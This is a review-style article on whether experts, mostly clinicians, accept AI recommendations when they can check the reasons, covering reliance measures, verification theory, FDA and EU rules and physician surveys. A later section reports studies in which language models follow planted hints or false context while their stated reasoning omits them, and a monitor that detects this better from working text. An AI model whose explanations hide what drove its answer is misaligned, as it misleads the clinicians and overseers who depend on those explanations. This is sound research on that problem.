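# Whether human experts follow machine-made decisions when they can check the reasons

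## What it means to follow a machine for reasons one can check

A decision aid is a computer system that recommends a decision, which a person may then accept, change or refuse. Researchers have tested these systems with doctors, auditors, air traffic controllers and police officers, and many of the systems display reasons with their advice. Many people believe professionals accept a machine's decision more readily when they can work through the reasons for it and agree with them.

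In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) studied 38 doctors in a simulated intensive care ward, with a mannequin as the patient. The simulated patient had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor examined the patient, read the chart and chose an hourly dose of fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed doses presented as a program's recommendations, with four kinds of reasons: how much better the program scored these doses than the alternatives, how it expected them to change the patient's short-term risk of death, which five measurements weighed most, and which three earlier patients most influenced the advice. The doctor then prescribed again. The researchers had composed the recommendations themselves.

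Every doctor in that ward received an explanation, meaning any information that comes with a recommendation to show why the system made it. Doctors can't check every explanation. A doctor can compare the five measurements with the chart and with what she knows of physiology, but she can't test a predicted change in mortality at the bedside. And if she had already planned to prescribe the dose on the screen, her prescription will match the machine's recommendation whether or not she reads the reasons.

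### The claim and its parts

Gregor and Benbasat gave the belief an academic form in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, a 1999 review of research on programs that explain themselves. They predicted that explanations that adequately justified the knowledge they offered would be more persuasive and would lead to greater trust, agreement and acceptance. By 2008, summaries of the research were presenting this prediction as a finding. Darlington wrote in *Using Explanation Facilities in Healthcare Expert Systems* that research had shown users were more likely to follow an expert system (a program that reasons from rules taken from human specialists) when it could explain itself.

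The claim combines three propositions: giving reasons raises acceptance, it does so because experts can check the reasons, and the effect is stronger in experts than in other people. Each needs its own comparison. A researcher can test the first by presenting the same advice with and without reasons. This does not test the second, since people may find the mere presence of an explanation reassuring. To test the second, the researcher has to vary how checkable or how sound the reasons are. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, describe an earlier experiment outside medicine in which explanations moved people further towards the advice, but the quality of the explanation made no difference. Such a result supports the first proposition and counts against the second.

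A domain expert, in this debate, is someone with training and experience in the task itself, such as diagnosing sepsis, rather than someone who knows how AI works. Testing the claim about expertise requires giving experts and novices the same advice. Even Darlington's summary, which is sympathetic to the claim, fits it poorly. He reports that justification raised acceptance among non-expert users, while experts tend to prefer a record of the program's steps, which they use to verify a conclusion or resolve a disagreement with it.

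There is also a gap between the word "decision" in the claim and what researchers usually study, which is advice that the expert may refuse. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) *Beyond Recommender* (2024)

 describes the prevailing arrangement in exactly these terms: the AI offers a recommendation, and a human accepts or rejects it. Few studies ask what experts do about a decision the machine has already made. Festor and colleagues came close with one extra question, whether the doctor would stop the recommended dose if a device were about to give it automatically. Doctors said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The researchers added the question because a doctor can disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous. Experts may therefore let an automated decision stand that they would never have adopted as advice, and results about the one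 do not carry over to the other.

### Forms of explanation

The examples in this table are inventions, apart from the one for strategy, which adapts a rule of thumb that Darlington mentions.

| Form | What it gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Program trace | The steps the program ran | "Pressure is below the limit and fluid has not raised it, so rule 12 selects noradrenaline." |
| Justification | The domain knowledge behind the conclusion | "Sepsis widens the blood vessels, and noradrenaline narrows them." |
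| Strategy | The order in which the program tackles the problem | "The patient is an alcoholic, so unusual causes of infection come first." |
| Feature importance | The inputs that weighed most | "Blood pressure, lactate, urine output, heart rate, age." |
| Similar cases | Past cases that resemble this one | "Three earlier patients with readings like these received this dose." |
| Counterfactual | A change in the inputs that would change the output | "At a pressure ten points higher, the recommended dose would halve." |
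| Marked image | The parts of a picture that weighed most | A coloured patch over the lower left lung on an X-ray |
| Cited evidence | A source the reader can open | A link to the relevant page of a sepsis guideline |
| A language model's written reasoning | A passage of prose that argues for the answer | "Two litres of fluid have not lifted the pressure, so a drug is the better next step." |

A trace can look like a justification on the screen without being one. According to Darlington, the researcher William Clancey tried to turn MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, into a tutor for junior doctors and found that it could not justify its rules. Its builders had stored only the rules of thumb that sufficed for a diagnosis, not the medical knowledge behind them. A reader of MYCIN's trace could confirm that the program had applied a rule, but needed outside knowledge to judge whether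 the rule was good medicine.

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output, but a faithful explanation can still be of little use to the person who has to check the advice. The dosing program that Nagendran and colleagues used in 2023 sorted patients into groups and then listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average. A doctor can learn something true from this list about how the program classified the patient, but not why the dose should help.

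A language model's written reasoning reads like a justification whether or not it reflects how the model produced the answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a study of how people's trust in an AI system affects their use of it, summarises earlier evidence that readers of long written explanations are prone to believe plausible ones without looking closely at their accuracy or logic. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) describes the effects of other forms of explanation, such as marked images and counterfactuals, as promising in individual scenarios but mixed and inconsistent across studies.

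### Measures of acceptance

Acceptance means that the person's final decision matches the machine's recommendation. It is easy to count, but it includes cases in which the person would have made the same decision without the machine. Suppose an expert agrees with the machine on 70 of 100 cases before seeing its advice, keeps those decisions, and switches to the machine's answer on 6 of the other 30. Her acceptance rate is 76 per cent, but her switching rate, the share of initial disagreements in which she adopts the machine's answer, is 20 per cent.

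In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance using only cases where the person and the machine disagree. They write it as Pr(a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H), where a is the final decision, y_AI the machine's recommendation and y_H the person's own earlier judgement. They argue that when the recommendation and the earlier judgement match, nobody can tell which one the person followed. To use this definition, researchers must record the person's judgement before showing the advice, which many experiments don't do.

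A dose can move part of the way, so studies of dosing measure the size of the shift:

(final dose − initial dose) ÷ (recommended dose − initial dose)

A doctor who first chooses a dose of 0.10, sees a recommendation of 0.30 and ends at 0.15 has a shift of 0.25, on a scale where 0 means she ignored the advice and 1 means she adopted it fully. If her first dose equals the recommendation, the formula divides by zero, so the shift cannot be measured for experts who already agree.

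Questionnaire ratings of agreement and trust are poor substitutes for measures of behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated reliance on a system and their tendency to follow its recommendations, which leaves more than 80 per cent of the variation unexplained. Among intensive-care doctors, Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between how useful doctors rated the explanations and how closely they followed the explained advice. Using eye-tracking glasses, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, found that doctors' ratings of an explanation did not correlate with how often they looked at it, though with only 19 doctors the study could have missed a modest relationship.

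Studies differ so much in these choices that *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of more than 100 papers, called for common frameworks. Two papers that both report "more acceptance" may have measured different things.

### Accepting more advice and deciding better

Acceptance, switching and shift do not measure whether the advice was right. In an invented example, an expert first disagrees with the machine in 100 yes-or-no cases. The machine is right in 50 of them and wrong in 50. The table shows how often the expert switches to the machine's answer.

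| | Machine right (50 cases) | Machine wrong (50 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasons | 20 | 20 |
| With reasons | 30 | 30 |

When given reasons, the expert accepts the advice in 60 cases instead of 40, but she makes 50 correct decisions either way. Without reasons, she accepts right advice in 20 cases and refuses wrong advice in 30, while with reasons she accepts right advice in 30 and refuses wrong advice in 20.

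Appropriate reliance usually means accepting advice when it is right and refusing it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and refusing right advice is under-reliance. A single score for appropriate reliance can mislead, because it can rise even when the expert gets no better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose a machine is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an expert who accepts 40 per cent of its advice at random starts accepting 60 per cent at random. On average, the number of correct decisions rises from 44 to 56.

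In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on whether participants followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent) as without (40.0 per cent). The paper cautions against interpreting the gain as a better ability to tell right advice from wrong.

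One remedy is to score the two abilities separately. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who started out wrong switches to the machine's right answer. Relative self-reliance is the share in which a person who started out right rejects the machine's wrong one. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples produced higher relative AI reliance than feature-based explanations did, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, notes that researchers have done little to establish whether they work across domains.

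Guo and colleagues object more fundamentally to the usual definition, because it judges each acceptance by how the case turned out, which the person could not know at the time. In the earlier example, the machine is right in 80 of 100 disagreements. If nothing on the screen helps the expert tell which 80, her best policy is to accept everything, which gives 80 correct decisions. If she accepts only 60 per cent, 12 cases count as over-reliance under the usual definition, but by Guo and colleagues' account she relies too little. They therefore divide the loss into two parts, that from following the machine too much or too little overall and that from following it in the wrong cases. If the claim about checking is correct, checkable reasons should reduce the second part.

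Two biases could interfere with checking a machine's reasons. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking at other evidence. Confirmation bias is the tendency to credit information that supports what one already thinks. If a doctor disagrees with a machine about a dose, automation bias would draw her towards the machine's dose, while confirmation bias would lead her to find fault with its reasons. If they agree on a wrong dose, both biases would make her less likely to catch the error. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which distinguishes agreement with a decision from agreement with its reasoning, cites evidence that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may scrutinise its reasoning less.

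### Rules in the United States and the European Union

Lawmakers have already built on parts of the claim. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act excluded some software for health professionals from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) page dates the act to 13 December 2016. Software must meet four conditions to qualify. It must not process medical images or signals, it must work from medical information such as records and guidelines, and it must support a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also be intended to enable the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them.

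The FDA's current guidance on those words dates from 29 January 2026, when it replaced a version issued earlier that month. In this nonbinding guidance, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, and flag missing data for the patient. In one of its examples, software remains a device when it ranks depression treatments based on clinical studies but does not supply the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

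On this reading, software meant for a critical, time-sensitive decision counts as a medical device, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review its reasons. An example is a program that detects sepsis from a patient's record and raises an alarm. A program that suggests several options for intravenous fluid from a hospital patient's daily blood results can fall outside the definition.

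The American rule uses a checkable basis to keep professionals from relying on the machine, whereas the popular belief is that it makes them more willing to accept the machine's advice. Both can be right only if checking leads professionals to accept good advice and reject bad advice. The rule calls for an opportunity to review the basis, and the FDA adds only that developers may sometimes need usability testing to see whether they have provided that opportunity.

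The EU's AI Act addresses this through human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply high-risk systems in a form that enables overseers "to correctly interpret" the output, to disregard, override or reverse it, and to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), who analyse the legal implications of that mention, describe the provider's duty as enabling awareness, though an overseer who is aware of a bias can still have it.

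These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union postponed them in an amending law of 8 July 2026, the Digital Omnibus. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

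The Act also contains a right to an explanation of a decision already taken. Under the European Commission's *Article 86* text, a person significantly affected by such a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in it. The professional who made the decision with the system's help has no matching right.

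## Why a checkable reason might persuade an expert, and why it might not

The American and European rules assume that a professional can judge a recommendation by its reasons, but her ability to do so depends on what the reasons contain. Many designers of explanations have approached this question using a model that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in 1958, which divides an argument into parts that a listener can challenge separately.

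### Toulmin's model of argument

In *The Uses of Argument*, Toulmin begins with a claim that someone disputes. If the challenger asks "What have you got to go on?", the speaker offers facts, which Toulmin calls data. The challenger may accept the facts and still ask "How do you get there?", and more facts won't answer that. The speaker needs a warrant, a general rule that permits the step from such data to such a claim. In Toulmin's example, Harry is a British subject (claim) because he was born in Bermuda (data), and the warrant is that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject. The nationality laws support the warrant, and Toulmin calls such support backing. A qualifier such as "probably" shows how strong the claim is, and a rebuttal states the exceptions.

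The table sets out two pieces of machine advice in this way. The audit example is from Ye and Johnson, who used Toulmin's model to write explanations for auditors. *A Framework for Organizing Justifications for Strategic Use in Adaptive Interaction Contexts* (Yetim, 2008) reproduces it. The medical example is from *Medical Arguments in an Automated Health Care System*, by Shankar, Tu and Musen, who built explanations for a program that advises on high blood pressure.

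| Part | Audit | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The firm is having liquidity problems | Add a thiazide diuretic |
| Data | The firm shows a cash overdraft | Only the upper blood pressure reading is high |
| Warrant | The firm has no money to repay its current debts as they fall due | This condition is a compelling reason to give the drug |
| Backing | Accounting principles treat a firm's other assets as less liquid than cash | The hypertension guideline and the medical literature |
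| Qualifier | "It is likely" | The strength of the recommendation |
| Rebuttal | Unless there are current reasons for the overdraft | Unless the program made a poor assumption about missing data |

An auditor who receives only the claim must either trust it or redo the analysis. If she also receives the data, she can check the bank statement to confirm the overdraft. She can test the warrant against what she knows of the firm, and might object that it has an unused credit line. She probably doesn't need the backing, since she learned those principles in training. The rebuttal may be the most useful part, because it directs her to information the program may have lacked, such as a large customer's payment due the next morning. She could confirm the payment by telephone, and that could overturn the claim.

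Older expert systems supplied only some of these parts. A rule such as "if there is a cash overdraft, conclude with certainty 0.8 that the firm has liquidity problems" contains data, a qualifier and a claim. A trace of such rules therefore lacks the warrant and backing, which a designer has to add, as Clancey found with MYCIN.

### The prediction that justifications win acceptance

Gregor and Benbasat based their prediction on this model. In Yetim's summary, they argue that explanations that follow Toulmin's scheme should persuade because they contain the elements that make arguments between people convincing. Ye and Johnson's experiment with auditors provided early support.

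Gregor and Benbasat also concluded from research on learning and mental effort that explanations matter to people who notice an anomaly, want to learn something or lack a particular piece of knowledge, and that people ignore explanations that take too much effort to get. An expert who sees nothing odd in a recommendation therefore has little cause to read the reasons for it. The reasons are most likely to change her decision when the advice surprises her and they are already on the screen.

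The prediction is about the form of an argument, and a wrong recommendation can have all six parts. Yetim wanted to organise justifications so that a shopping system could choose the one most likely to persuade a customer to buy. Aslan and Greve (2024), in *Unpacking AI Advice for Decision-Making*, likewise offer their version of Toulmin's model to practitioners as a way to build more persuasive AI systems. That may suit a shop, but a hospital wants the reasons to be persuasive only when the advice is right.

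### Fok and Weld's theory of verification

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, asked when explanations lead to complementary performance, in which a person and a machine together do better than either would alone. This is a harder test than persuasion. In their theory, an explanation helps only so far as it lets the person verify whether the recommendation is correct.

Fok and Weld's clearest case is a maze. A machine answers "yes" when asked whether a route leads to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must trust the answer or solve the maze herself. If the machine draws the route, she can trace it in seconds. The case resembles earlier maze experiments that varied how much work this check took. They compare the maze to the class of mathematical problems called NP-complete, in which a solution may take very long to find but little time to check. One such problem is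 to decide whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring may take an enormous search, but anyone can check a finished colouring one connection at a time.

Some explanations let a person check a machine's answer more fully than others. If the route a machine draws through a maze crosses a wall, that route fails, but another may exist. Fok and Weld expect that a drawing of 90 per cent of a route would still save enough work to help. They expect no such benefit if the question is which of three exits is nearest and the machine draws a route to only one, because the person would need the shortest routes to all three. A recommended drug dose is closer to the three-exit problem than to the simple maze, since the doctor wants to know whether the dose is better than the alternatives, and reasons in favour of one dose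 can't settle that.

The same kind of explanation can let a reader check a machine's answer in one task but not in another. A reader can confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm from one highlighted sentence in a trusted source. But highlighted praise in a film review doesn't show whether the reviewer liked the film, because the next paragraph may call it terrible. The reader still has to read the whole review, even if the highlights accurately show what drove the machine's answer.

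Some explanations help by exposing an obvious mistake. If a program diagnoses lung cancer but highlights a mark outside the lung, a radiologist has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld expect this to be rare, because machines often give credible reasons for wrong answers. Machines can also give bad reasons for right answers, and an expert who rejects the reason may then reject a correct answer. Even if she avoids that mistake, she has to solve the problem herself. Nobody can verify in advance an outcome that depends partly on chance, such as whether a defendant will reoffend next year.

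Fok and Weld used the theory to reinterpret earlier experiments, which they listed as 29 combinations of study and task. In 24 of them, the explanation did not let people verify the answer. In 21 of those, the person and machine together did not outperform the better of the two working alone. In the other three they did, but so did teams that saw only the recommendation and a confidence score. In the remaining five combinations, which included a maze and trivia questions, people could verify the answer, and the team outperformed the better of the two working alone.

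This match between theory and results is perfect, but Fok and Weld judged which explanations were verifiable after the results were available. They classed written reasons about long documents as unverifiable in a study where these had failed, but as verifiable in another where they had succeeded and people could interact with the machine. That may be right, but a sceptic could sort the studies differently. Only one of the 29 tasks, the treatment of sepsis, was medical.

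Fok and Weld connect the theory to research on human groups, in which one member with the right answer to a mathematical puzzle was enough to persuade the rest, provided that member could demonstrate it. One condition is that the others know enough to recognise a correct solution. An experienced auditor may meet that condition where a trainee does not. Checkable reasons should therefore persuade experts more easily than novices, as is popularly claimed, but only on questions with a demonstrable answer. Fok and Weld say that loan decisions and predictions of reoffending have no such answer, and they count medical applications among the tasks in which the usual explanations do not let people verify the machine's answer.

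### Outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance

Fok and Weld call the usual definition of appropriate reliance "outcome-graded", meaning that it judges reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. They share Guo and colleagues' objection to it. Suppose two loan applicants submit identical information and the machine gives the same advice about both, but one repays and the other defaults. Under this definition, an officer who follows the advice both times relies appropriately once and inappropriately once, although she had no way to tell the applicants apart.

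People can also score well on outcome-graded reliance and still make poor decisions. In Fok and Weld's example, a machine that sorts images into 1,000 classes is right only 10 per cent of the time, but a person can always tell from its reasons whether it is right. Working alone, Avery is 80 per cent accurate and Blake 50 per cent. Both accept the machine's correct answers and solve the other cases themselves, which brings Avery to 82 per cent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) and Blake to 55 per cent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5). The outcome-graded definition gives both a nearly perfect score.

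Fok and Weld prefer a definition they call strategy-graded reliance. A person relies appropriately if she accepts advice when she can expect the machine to do better than she would, and refuses it otherwise. She may not need the machine's reasons to do this. Someone who is right 60 per cent of the time and has a machine that is right 99.999 per cent of the time should take its advice without checking the reasons. An experienced photographer needs no explanation from the camera to override automatic exposure in snow, because she already knows it fails there. On this definition, an expert who ignores the reasons may be acting sensibly.

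### An illustration with probabilities

An invented example shows how checking a machine's reasons should affect whether an expert accepts its decisions. The machine is right in 70 of 100 cases. Its reasons look sound to the expert in 90 per cent of the cases where it is right and in 40 per cent of those where it is wrong.

| | Reasons look sound | Reasons look unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 63 cases | 7 cases |
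| Machine wrong | 12 cases | 18 cases |
| Total | 75 cases | 25 cases |
| Chance that the advice is right | 84% | 28% |

Before reading the reasons, the expert should think the advice 70 per cent likely to be right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, raises that to 84 per cent (63/75) if the reasons look sound and lowers it to 28 per cent (7/25) if they don't. Her belief does not change on average, because 0.75 × 84 + 0.25 × 28 = 70.

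How reasons affect acceptance depends on how sure the expert must be before she acts. A lenient expert follows any advice that is more likely right than wrong. Without reasons she follows all 100 recommendations, and with reasons she follows 75. If these are yes-or-no questions, so that rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer, her correct decisions rise from 70 to 81 even though she follows less advice.

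A strict expert follows a recommendation only if she thinks it is at least 80 per cent likely to be right, which is reasonable if accepting wrong advice does four times as much harm as accepting right advice does good. She follows no recommendations without reasons and 75 with them. She gains 63 units from the right ones and loses 48 from the wrong ones, a net gain of 15. The same reasons, read with the same care, lead her to accept more recommendations and the other expert to accept fewer.

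An expert's average belief that the machine is right can justifiably rise if she underrates it to begin with. Suppose she gives it a 50 per cent chance of being right when the true figure is 70. Sound-looking reasons raise her estimate to 69 per cent and unsound-looking ones lower it to 14. Because sound-looking reasons are more common, her average estimate rises to about 55 per cent.

Suppose the machine produces more polished reasons, which look sound in 80 per cent of the cases where its advice is wrong. The advice then has only a 72 per cent chance of being right when the reasons look sound, and still has a 54 per cent chance when they don't. The lenient expert should go back to accepting everything and the strict expert to accepting nothing. If reasons look sound equally often in right and wrong cases, they give no information about whether the advice is right, so neither expert should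 change her belief, and any rise in acceptance comes from persuasion alone.

A program usually computes its reasons from the same chart that the expert can read. Jessica Hullman writes in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about a paper with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun, that a perfectly rational decision-maker would learn nothing from such an explanation. Real people miss things, so an explanation can help a doctor get more out of the chart or compare the machine's use of a measurement with her own. But it can't give her more than an ideal reader would get from the chart alone. Hullman recommends that researchers calculate this limit before they test an explanation on people. If using the details of each case is barely better than making the same decision for everyone, even a good explanation can't help much.

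### Two other ways that reasons can persuade

Reasons may also persuade experts who haven't checked them. On one account, explaining a conclusion makes it seem more likely, because to follow the explanation a reader has to picture how the conclusion could be true. Fok and Weld cite several studies in which the mere presence of an explanation increased trust. If every explanation raised the strict expert's belief from 70 to 85 per cent, she would accept all 100 recommendations, gaining 70 units and losing 120, for a net loss of 50.

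Another explanation is that confirmation bias leads experts to accept reasons that match their own view and dismiss those that don't, whether or not the advice is right. In *User acceptance of knowledge-based system recommendations*, Giboney, Brown and colleagues studied how such a match affects acceptance. They were concerned with detecting lies, for example at borders, a task people get right only about half the time, so a match with a person's own reasoning is very weak evidence that the machine is right. In work where experts are usually right, a match is real evidence, and it misleads only experts who give it more weight than their own record justifies.

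Experiments can tell these accounts apart. If experts are persuaded by checking the reasons, being able to check should raise their acceptance of right advice more than of wrong advice. If the mere presence of an explanation persuades them, it should raise both equally. If they are persuaded by advice that matches their own view, acceptance should depend on whether they already agree, which experiments with air traffic controllers and police officers vary directly.

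### Faithful and merely plausible reasons

An expert who wants to verify a single answer doesn't need to know how the machine reached it. Fok and Weld point out that people often answer by quick intuition and work out a justification afterwards. That justification misdescribes how they reached the answer, but it is enough for verification if it proves the answer correct.

A reason that checks out can still mislead an expert about later cases if the advice was based on something else. Suppose a language model advises a doctor to stop a drug because an earlier note in the record says to, but gives the patient's poor kidney function as the reason. The doctor checks the kidney results and the guideline, finds that both support the advice, and rightly accepts it. For the next patient, the earlier note is a mistake. The model still follows it, and the doctor, who believes the advice depends on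 kidney function, has no warning. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compares this to a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student does well in the exam until a question depends on a subtle sign in the heart tracing.

To estimate how often a model's explanation omits something that influenced its answer, researchers add a misleading cue to a question and look for it in the explanation. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints towards a wrong answer. Models switched to the hinted answer in about 10,000 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent.

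These rates depend heavily on the method. Research from 2025 had found a rate of 39 per cent for the model DeepSeek-R1, while Young found 74.8 per cent, probably in part because his hints were more explicit. His overall figure rose from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent when the same answers were classified a second way. The rate also depends on which text is read. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in 87.5 per cent of the working text the models produced before answering, but in only 28.6 per cent of the answers.

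Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, found the same gap in medicine. They added one false sentence to each question, either an invented clinical claim or a bare assertion that a wrong option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21 per cent of the time after the invented claim and 49 per cent after the bare assertion. In a subset of 1,153 questions, 87 per cent of its responses to the bare assertion did not mention the assertion.

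A doctor usually sees only such a response, because the companies behind the leading models withhold the full working text. Linzmayer and Elhadad found that an automated monitor caught 78 per cent of the corrupted decisions, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, when it read an open model's working text and had guidance on what to look for. The monitor never caught more than 32 per cent when it read only the responses.

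In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro medical questions, then removed the steps of each model's stated reasoning one at a time and asked again. Removing a step changed the answer only about 10 per cent of the time. This probably makes the stated reasoning look less relevant to the answers than it was, since a sound argument with several independent supports would also survive the loss of one. Their test with wrong hints is stronger evidence that stated reasoning can omit what influenced an answer. The models chose the hinted answer in 74 to 85 per cent of cases, but the hint appeared in only about half of Claude's explanations and almost none of the other two models'.

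*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to this kind of test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, since an explanation may leave out one influence and still describe others correctly. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help predict its other answers. Researchers gave one model's explanation to a second model, which then predicted the first model's answer to a related case. The explanations improved these predictions for every model evaluated. A doctor can therefore learn something from a model's reasons about how it will handle similar patients, but she can't count on them to reveal a mistaken note or a stray hint.

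Reading the working text would take doctors effort, which is the obstacle Gregor and Benbasat identified. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), researchers kept this text from primary care doctors, largely because it was too long to read before seeing the patient. They doubt it would have improved the doctors' diagnoses, but they did not test this.

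## What experts say they want from a machine's reasons

Theories about checking assume that experts want to read a machine's reasons. Physicians have told researchers for more than 40 years that they do, but this doesn't show whether a doctor who asks for reasons will also follow the advice that comes with them.

### The 1981 survey of physicians

*An analysis of physician attitudes regarding computer-based clinical consultation systems* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) surveyed 146 physicians about programs that advise on diagnosis and treatment. Shortliffe had developed one such program, MYCIN. Eighty-five of the physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford University in August 1980, and received the questionnaire about a month before it. The other 61 worked at Stanford's medical school or in affiliated practices and had not signed up. They were the 41 per cent who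 replied out of 149 such doctors contacted.

The doctors marked which of eight medical uses of computers they would accept, judged 17 predictions about how advice programs would affect medicine, and rated 15 statements about what such programs should be able to do. The ratings ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The table gives the averages for eight of the 15 statements.

| Rank | An advice program should... | Average rating |
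|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| 2 | Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| 3 | Show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| 4 | Make tests and treatments more cost-efficient | 0.85 |
| 7 | Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| 13 | Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| 14 | Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
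| 15 | Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave dogmatic advice, even a very accurate one, but their questionnaire can't support that conclusion. Both statements about accuracy were about a program that never makes mistakes. A doctor who doesn't expect that may still want the program to be right as often as a specialist, and no statement covered this lower standard. Nobody had to choose between an accurate program that gave no reasons and a less accurate one that did.

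In this survey, "acceptance" meant the number of computer uses, out of eight, that a doctor approved of, not whether the doctor followed a particular piece of advice. Even on that measure, stronger demands did not bring more acceptance. After the course, the average rating across the 15 demands rose from 0.44 to 0.72, while the average number of approved uses rose only from 5.8 to 6.0, which could be chance. Only half of those attending filled in the second questionnaire.

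### Ratings of imagined systems

Researchers can learn what matters to people without asking them directly, by varying the features of a described system and seeing how people's ratings change. Ríos-Díaz (2026) did this with 275 Spanish healthcare professionals in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*. Each professional rated 16 short written cases about clinical AI. The cases varied three signals about outcomes (the system's accuracy, the timing of the intervention and the patient's prognosis) and five about process (a familiar interface, explainability, consensus in the team, supervision and personalisation).

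Ríos-Díaz analysed the ratings with a linear mixed model, which gives each person a separate baseline and adds an amount for each signal:

trust rating = person's baseline + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ... + β₈x₈ + error

In the simplest coding, x is 1 when a signal is present (or high) and 0 when it is absent (or low), so each β is the average change in the rating when that signal goes from 0 to 1 and the other seven stay the same. The β was 0.71 for a familiar interface, 0.64 for team consensus, 0.63 for explainability and 0.10 for stated accuracy. On these figures, a less accurate system that explains itself would earn more trust than a more accurate one that doesn't.

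Comparing 0.63 with 0.10 needs some care because each coefficient depends on how far the study changed the signal. Raising stated accuracy from 85 to 95 per cent would probably change ratings less than raising it from 55 to 95, whereas adding an explanation where there was none is about as large a change as that signal allows. Ríos-Díaz also reports that the process signals made up 80.3 per cent of the total size of the effects. Five of the eight signals were process signals, so they would have made up 62.5 per cent if all eight had mattered equally.

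The coefficient for a familiar interface is harder to reconcile with the popular claim than the one for accuracy. A familiar interface is no evidence that a diagnosis is correct, yet it raised trust slightly more than explainability did. Explainability may therefore also have raised trust by making the product seem respectable. The ratings can't settle this, because a professional who rates a system from a description has no patient to treat and faces no consequences if the advice is wrong.

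Explanations ranked lower in studies that asked in other ways. For *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six healthcare professionals and surveyed 41. The professionals consistently asked for explanations, but clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability as reasons to trust a system. The researchers recruited by e-mail, mostly around Navarra in Spain, and warn that people already interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. Among the American public, accuracy outweighed every other attribute in a study that Healthcare Purchasing News reported in *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026). Patients and professionals may differ, but that would not explain why explainability came near the top in one Spanish study of professionals and below clinical validation in the other. People asked for a ranking may name what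 they think should matter, while their ratings of vignettes also reflect other things.

### Ratings of explanations that experts have read

Experts who say on a questionnaire that they want an "explanation" may mean different things by the word, and they often dislike the explanations they get. In *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Simkute (2024) reviewed research on experts using AI and concluded that they don't engage with explanations because they find them frustrating and unhelpful. They reject many as too technical or irrelevant to the task. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The AI experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use the output and what to do about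 it.

Doctors also seem to want explanations with medical content. According to *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report on a study with clinical scenarios, physicians and stand-ins for patients both valued causal and mechanistic explanations, which describe what produced a condition and how. The stand-ins were more satisfied than the physicians with explanations of what would have changed the result. The physicians' preference is consistent with experts wanting reasons they can check, but it doesn't show that they check them.

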